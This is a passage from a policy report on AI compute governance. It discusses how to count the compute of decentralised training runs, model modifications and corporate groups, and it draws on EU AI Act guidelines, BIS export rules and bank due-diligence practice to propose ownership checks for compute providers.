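The system depends on parties honestly declaring that they are part of a shared run. A party that gives no run number looks like any other customer, and its provider has no record of the other parties' jobs. The hub can penalise false declarations and ask questions when several customers with matching start dates regularly exchange data. Neither measure helps much against contributors too small for any provider to report.

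### Who the provider is under EU law

The EU's AI Act also has to choose a responsible party, which it calls the model's "provider". (This is the organisation that offers the model, not the compute provider.) The act defines it as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the definition to several kinds of collaboration:

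- If B develops a model for A and A places it on the market, A is the provider.
- If A uploads its model to a site that C hosts, A is still the provider.
- If a consortium has a model developed for it and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. As the guidelines are worded, Hugging Face would probably have been the provider of BLOOM, EleutherAI of GPT-NeoX-20B and Covenant AI of Covenant-72B. Supplying chips does not by itself make anyone a provider. The provider is harder to identify when contributors own a model together, as Pluralis describes for its 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B. The collective might then be the provider, but it is unclear whom the Commission would write to.

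A compute tier could also choose one party, which spares small contributors, but the test of who places a model on the market suits a tier less well. A group that trains a model and keeps it private may have no provider under the EU AI Act, whereas a compute provider needs to know from the first day who is in charge. The EU rules partly deal with timing, because a model provider has to estimate the model's compute before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

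### When modifying a model makes a firm responsible

Many firms start from a model trained by someone else. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. With a fixed threshold, the same modification could therefore make a firm a provider if the model was large but not if it was small.

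If the firm doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed figure replaces the fraction. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the EU's "systemic risk" class of most capable models, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) if it is not. Most original models took more compute than the 10^25 or 10^23 FLOP used here, so a firm rarely benefits from not knowing the actual amount.

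Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-3 is a good test case. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Z.ai model with 12 billion active parameters. Z.ai reported 23 trillion training tokens for the GLM-4.5 series. If the base model used all of them, it took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the one-third threshold at 5.5 × 10^23. Prime Intellect has said that it used 512 H200 chips for about two months, which at full speed would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It would therefore exceed the threshold if its chips averaged more than about 21 percent utilisation. Utilisation in reinforcement learning could easily be above or below that, and part of the time went on experiments. If Prime Intellect had been unable to estimate Z.ai's compute, the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have applied, and the company would almost certainly have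 exceeded it.

A firm that passes the test has to document only its own changes, unless the original model was in the systemic-risk class, in which case the firm takes on the full duties for such models. When a customer asks the original developer to modify the model, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the model's parameters. By that measure, OpenAI may have been the modifier of the model it made for Harvey.

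The test is applied to one firm at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose a model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One firm adds 1.9 × 10^24, and a second firm then adds 2.5 × 10^24 to the modified model. Each addition is about 32 percent of the compute already used, so neither firm becomes a provider, although the training compute now totals 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission says that few modifications meet the criterion today and that it may change its approach. It can also place a model in the systemic-risk class by its own decision.

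A provider can count the compute that the modifying firm uses, so a compute tier doesn't need a test like this. INTELLECT-3's training would count as Prime Intellect's use whether it took 20 or 60 percent as much compute as training the original model.

### How large decentralised runs could become

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. At the end of 2025, decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Epoch AI thinks internet connections will not limit these runs for long, because developers have several untried ways to send less data. It expects the main limit to be the number of chips a project can attract, and uses two older networks as a guide to that number.

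| Network | Assumption | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins | Its record speed of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, kept up for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Bitcoin mining | Its $30 billion of equipment, spent instead on AI chips in a network with about a gigawatt of power | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

Both assumptions are generous. Volunteers would have to keep up Folding@home's record speed for over three months, on chips that train models as efficiently as they simulate proteins. At half that speed, the run would only just reach 10^25. Bitcoin miners invested because the network paid them, so the second figure depends on AI projects offering similar rewards.

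Raw FLOP counts also overstate what a decentralised run achieves. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group of chips to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the compute by a third. If the same trend held up to 10,000 groups, a run would need six times as much compute for the same result, though nobody has tested it at that size.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the current twentyfold annual growth could last three to six years. These figures are inconsistent, because at that rate even 5,000-fold growth takes less than three years. Either growth slows or the runs reach the limit sooner. Even the lower estimate matters for a tier at 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B was 21 times below that threshold in March 2026, so one more year of twentyfold growth would bring decentralised runs close to it. No larger decentralised run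 appears to have finished by early December, which suggests that growth has slowed.

The models have also been unremarkable so far. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024.

### Whether customer checks can reach them

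*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that if decentralised training keeps growing, regulators will have no single point of control and could become less able to detect the largest training runs within a decade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers split runs much more feasible than before but is unsure how likely anyone is to attempt them. A provider might notice the pattern of data that its customers exchange, but the paper expects this to be difficult unless providers share information. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement relies on large data centers, decentralised projects limit which models regulation can affect.

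The figures from Covenant-72B support part of this. Its batch sizes and timings imply a run of about 81 days and roughly 260,000 chip-hours of accepted work. If a single company had done all of it, the total would still have been below the reporting floor suggested earlier, 690,000 chip-hours a year. The run escaped notice mainly because it was small. A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would need about 355 peers like Covenant-72B's at a time, and the work done in each peer's place would be only 2 or 3 percent of the floor. Provider reports would then miss the whole run, even if the records were perfect.

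The peers that trained Covenant-72B used data-centre GPUs, not gaming computers. Cruz puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour, so a peer that stayed for the whole run would have spent nearly $100,000. Many peers probably rented from companies that could apply light identity checks. The run also had central points where an authority could have started its enquiries. Gauntlet's validator chose which contributions to accept, and the peers stored their updates with one company, Cloudflare.

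The coordinator of a shared training run should have to register it, regardless of the contributors' size. This would cover projects like Covenant-72B, whose organisers publish their names and methods, but not a group that hid its coordinator and recruited only small contributors. For now, such a group would struggle to get enough chips, because open projects recruit by advertising. If the largest decentralised runs pass 10^25 FLOP, the difficulty of recruiting in secret will offer less protection, and customer checks alone will not make up for that.

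### Small contributors and open science

BigScience, the project that trained BLOOM, had researchers from more than 250 institutions. Under a rule that counts all of a run's compute for every party, each institution would have entered the tier if BLOOM had passed the threshold. At one day of staff time per institution, the checks would have taken about a working year. Some small laboratories would probably have withdrawn, especially if entering the tier also affected their unrelated accounts.

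At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this burden is still mostly hypothetical. Apertus stayed below that threshold, and so should Marin 535B-A23B, an open model with 23 billion active parameters that began training in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the team is documenting the entire run in public. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that researchers from Stanford, Open Athena and the wider open-source community are working on the model together and plan to use about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A capacity threshold is more likely to affect such projects. Marin's 11 racks of Nvidia chips provide about 32 million TPP, well over the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 export rule, though that rule doesn't cover customers like Marin. Apertus used up to 4,096 chips, or about 65 million TPP, which also exceeds the higher capacity threshold of 51 million suggested earlier.

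Exempting all non-profit projects would be simple but too broad, because an organisation's legal form is a poor guide to what its model can do, and companies could work through a friendly foundation. The Commission protected research in a better way, by adjusting its proposed threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP. It did so after deciding that the act should not cover the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. The act also exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they have systemic risk.

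A compute tier could follow the same approach by limiting who is checked. The checks would always cover the coordinator of a run above the threshold. They would cover another party only if it supplied at least a tenth of the threshold, helped direct the run or received the model before its public release. The coordinator would list everyone else by name. In the example, the checks would cover A, B and C, because each supplied more than 10^24 FLOP. In a project like BigScience, most institutions would only appear on the list.

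Public supercomputing centres already ask applicants who they are and what they plan to compute, so a provider or regulator could reduce the work further by accepting that review instead of repeating it. The hub could also use public training logs, like Marin's, to verify a run's total compute without an audit. The run should still count, however, because anyone can download an open model after its release, including people who would never have passed the checks.

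## One corporate group counted under different rules

In the invented example, company P wholly owns A, owns half of the joint venture J and controls V by contract. Over twelve months, P used 4 units of compute, A used 3, J used 4 and V used 5, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. The tier starts at 10 units. The table gives the group's total under eight counting rules. In every row except the second, a hub adds up the figures from all three providers. The training-only row leaves out P's 2 units of inference and assumes that A and J did only training.

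| Counting rule | Calculation | Total | In the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single run or company | V 5 | 5 | No |
| Most that one provider sees | P 4 + J 4, at provider X | 8 | No |
| Majority ownership | P 4 + A 3 | 7 | No |
| Half or more, venture in full | P 4 + A 3 + J 4 | 11 | Yes |
| Half or more, venture pro rata | P 4 + A 3 + J 2 | 9 | No |
| Half or more, venture in full, training only | P 2 + A 3 + J 4 | 9 | No |
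| Majority ownership plus contractual control | P 4 + A 3 + V 5 | 12 | Yes |
| Everything | P 4 + A 3 + J 4 + V 5 | 16 | Yes |

Whether the rule counts V matters most. If it does, and a hub adds up the providers' figures, the group is in the tier however the rule treats joint ventures and inference. Even a rule that requires majority ownership and counts only training gives 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, which just reaches the threshold. If the rule leaves V out, the group reaches 11 at most, and it falls below the threshold if the rule excludes inference, counts only half of J's use, or requires majority ownership.

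The largest total in the table is 3.2 times the smallest, so for a group with the same structure, the eight rules disagree only if its full use is at least 10 units but less than 32. That much compute costs about $14 million to $44 million a year at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. A group that uses more is in the tier under every rule, and one that uses less is out under every rule.

### A company bought in month seven

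Suppose P bought A at the start of month seven, and A had used all 3 of its units by then. Under the "half or more" rule, with the venture counted in full, P's total is 11 if A's use before the purchase counts towards it and 8 if it doesn't.

EU merger control uses the approach that gives 11. The European Commission starts from a firm's latest audited accounts and adjusts them for later purchases and sales. It counts the acquired company's whole year toward the buyer and none of it toward the seller. This makes sense for a test of how large a firm will be from now on.

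International accounting standards use the method that gives 8. A parent includes a subsidiary's income and costs only from the day it gains control until the day it loses it, because the accounts measure what the group earned. The notes to the accounts must also give the revenue the group would have had if it had owned that year's acquisitions from the start of the year.

Some companies have lowered their taxes by acquiring another company's history or escaping their own. A US company's unused tax losses stay with it when it is sold, and investors used to buy failed companies to deduct those losses from their own profits. The law now limits the yearly deduction after a change of majority ownership. US employers with many past layoffs pay a higher rate for unemployment insurance, so some moved their staff to a new company with a clean record. Since 2004, federal law has required states to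 transfer the old record if substantially the same people own or run both companies.

A company near the threshold wants to get rid of its past compute use, which makes that use more like a layoff record than a tax loss. Assigning each day's use to that day's owner, as suggested earlier, stops a seller from shedding it. But this rule gives P a total of only 8, and it would let P wait for an outside company to finish a large run, then buy that company and its model without taking on its past use. Past use should therefore count toward both the buyer and the seller. As with joint ventures, the double count does little harm.

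P would then enter the tier when it bought A. If P and J continued at the same rate and A stayed idle, A's old use would drop out of the window at half a unit a month, and P would leave the tier in month 15.

For the seller, the rule should have these consequences:

- A's 3 units stay in the seller's total until they drop out of the window, which takes until the end of month 18.
- The seller reports the sale date and the buyer's name to the hub. Until it does, any new use by A also counts towards the seller.
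- After reporting, the seller has no responsibility for A's new use, unless it still controls A or has kept a right to use A's chips.

A seller could also transfer A's staff, models and cloud contracts to the buyer and keep the empty company. A's past compute use should count toward the buyer's total in that case as well.

California's SB 53 tests a group's revenue for the previous year, but it similarly does not specify whether an affiliate bought since then counts.

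### Red Flag 29 and the meaning of "knowledge"

These calculations assume that the provider knows who owns its customers. The suspended Affiliates Rule includes a procedure for exporters that don't know. The rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to official export guidance for when an exporter knows that a firm on a restricted list owns part of a customer, but not whether the firm owns half.

According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), an exporter with "knowledge" that a foreign customer has a listed owner has "an affirmative duty" to find out the percentage. If it can't, it has to get any licence that the listed owner itself would need, unless an exception applies. The application must explain what the exporter did to find the percentage and why it failed. If officials then establish that listed firms own less than half, they return the application and note that no licence is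 required. The procedure could still change, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) leaves public comments on the rule for later rulemaking. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

As in the remote-access rule, "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. Under the BIS definition, officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts. In its guidance, BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to discourage customers from discussing who will use a product. BIS also warns that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. A compute provider could not protect itself by removing the question about parent companies from its sign-up form. If one of its engineers learned that P's staff were directing V's work,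 officials might treat the provider as knowing it too.

Enforcement has begun to rely on this wider meaning. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) describes a $140 million resolution from July 2025 over Cadence's exports of chip-design tools to China. Cadence had supplied a customer whose name was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The BIS part of the resolution was based on what Cadence had reason to know, as well as what it actually knew.

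Knowledge triggers Red Flag 29, but an exporter can be liable under the Affiliates Rule even if it had no idea that a listed firm owned half of the customer. Its ignorance can still affect the penalty. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Affiliates Rule* (2025) adds that BIS gives heavy weight to a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring a case. Morrison Foerster explain that the remote-access rule is less strict because it requires knowledge at the time of the transaction.

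Strict liability would be too harsh for a compute tier. A provider that missed V's contracts after asking sensible questions has made an understandable mistake, and fining it would encourage providers to turn away any customer with a complicated structure. The knowledge standard fits better because it still covers a provider that chose not to ask.

### Relying on the customer's own statement

Under the BIS guidance, an exporter has no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells it unless there is a warning sign or the regulations specifically require a check. But uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user is itself a warning sign, particularly for advanced computing products, whose suppliers normally have that information.

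US banks also rely on customers' statements. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) that banks have to identify the 25 percent owners and someone with significant responsibility for controlling the company. The customer can certify this on a form. Under the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* (2024), the bank may rely on the answers unless it knows facts that would reasonably call them into question. It has to verify the identity of the people named, for example from a passport, but it doesn't have to prove they own the shares. In later guidance, FinCEN tells banks that suspect a customer of evading the requirements to consider refusing or closing the account and reporting the suspicion.

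V might pass this check without making a false statement. It could name its two nominal shareholders as the owners and its chief executive as the person in charge, and all three would have genuine passports. P might never appear, because the form requires the names of people, not companies, and P holds no shares. A compute provider can use the same kind of certification, but it needs to ask different questions, above all about parent companies and contracts that give someone else the voting rights.

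It would also have little to check the answers against, now that the US government has eliminated most ownership reporting (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). Commercial databases help, but Miller & Chevalier warns that these may miss some companies because certain countries obscure the data. The firm suggests that exporters add their own questionnaires or certifications.

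### What a provider should do, in order

1. Ask. Before the contract starts, the customer names everyone who holds 25 percent or more of it, any company that controls its votes or board, and any group whose accounts include it. It also lists purchases and sales of companies in the past twelve months. A senior manager signs the answers.
2. Verify. For a customer below the reporting floor of 1 unit a year, the signed answers are enough unless something looks wrong. Above the floor, the provider checks them against the share register, the voting contracts and the audited accounts.
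3. Watch for change. The customer reports any change of owner within a week. The provider also watches its own payment and login records, as described earlier.
4. Recalculate. The hub works out the group's total again from the date of the change, including past use, and tells every provider that serves the group if its tier has changed.

Banks are moving away from repeating the ownership check at every new account. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that a proposal of 17 November would make an existing waiver of that requirement permanent. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. Compute providers should likewise repeat the check when a customer's ownership changes rather than when it opens a new account. A large customer may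 open dozens of accounts in a year under the same owner, and V could come under new control without opening any.

A provider may finish the second step and still not know who owns the customer. If it counted the customer alone, V could stay out of the higher tier with its 5 units by refusing to answer. Refusing service immediately would be too severe, since some customers need time to get documents from abroad. A better default, modelled on Red Flag 29, is to put any such customer above the reporting floor in the higher tier until the provider knows who owns it.

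If the customer refuses to answer, the provider should suspend the account after, say, 30 days, which would be halfway through V's 60-day run. If the customer has answered fully but the documents leave real doubt, the provider should send the file to the regulator, with a note of what the provider tried, and let the work continue. Widely spread ownership can still count as known, since a listed company whose largest shareholder has 6 percent can show that nobody owns half.

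### How errors combine

Fixing one part of a counting rule can achieve little if another part still fails. The next table shows the largest total anyone would see for P's group, depending on whether the rule combines affiliates and whether a hub adds up the providers' figures.

| | Each company counted alone | All affiliates combined |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider counts alone | 5 | 8 |
| A hub adds up all providers | 5 | 16 |

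Combining affiliates without a hub raises the total from 5 to 8, which is still below the tier. A hub without an ownership test leaves the total at 5, because each of the four companies uses only one provider. Using both a hub and an ownership test raises the total to 16.

Missing a link matters less when the rule covers more links. Suppose the hub knows about P and is equally likely to discover each of P's links to the other companies. If the rule counts A, J and V, finding any two of them brings P's total to 10 or more, but if it leaves out V, the hub has to find both A and J to reach 10.

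| Chance of finding each link | P enters the tier if V counts | P enters the tier if V doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 97 percent | 81 percent |
| 70 percent | 78 percent | 49 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent |

The calculation treats missed links as independent events, so it understates how hard it would be to find a group that hid all its links in the same way.

A customer can also get around a long window by repeatedly moving its work to new companies. Suppose it uses 1 unit a month and moves to a newly registered company every four months. No company's total ever exceeds 4 units, so a twelve-month window records no higher total than a four-month one. A change of name is easier to handle because the company keeps its legal entity identifier, whereas a new company gets a new one.

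One remedy, taken from the unemployment-insurance rule, is to carry over the old record when the same people own or run both companies. Two of the warning signs in the BIS guidance would help providers find such cases: a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, or it orders something the supplier designed for a company now on the list. For compute, the equivalents would be shared engineers and checkpoints. The provider would report the match, and the hub would carry over the old use unless the customer could show that the two companies were unrelated. In the example, the customer's total would then reach 10 at the end of the tenth month.
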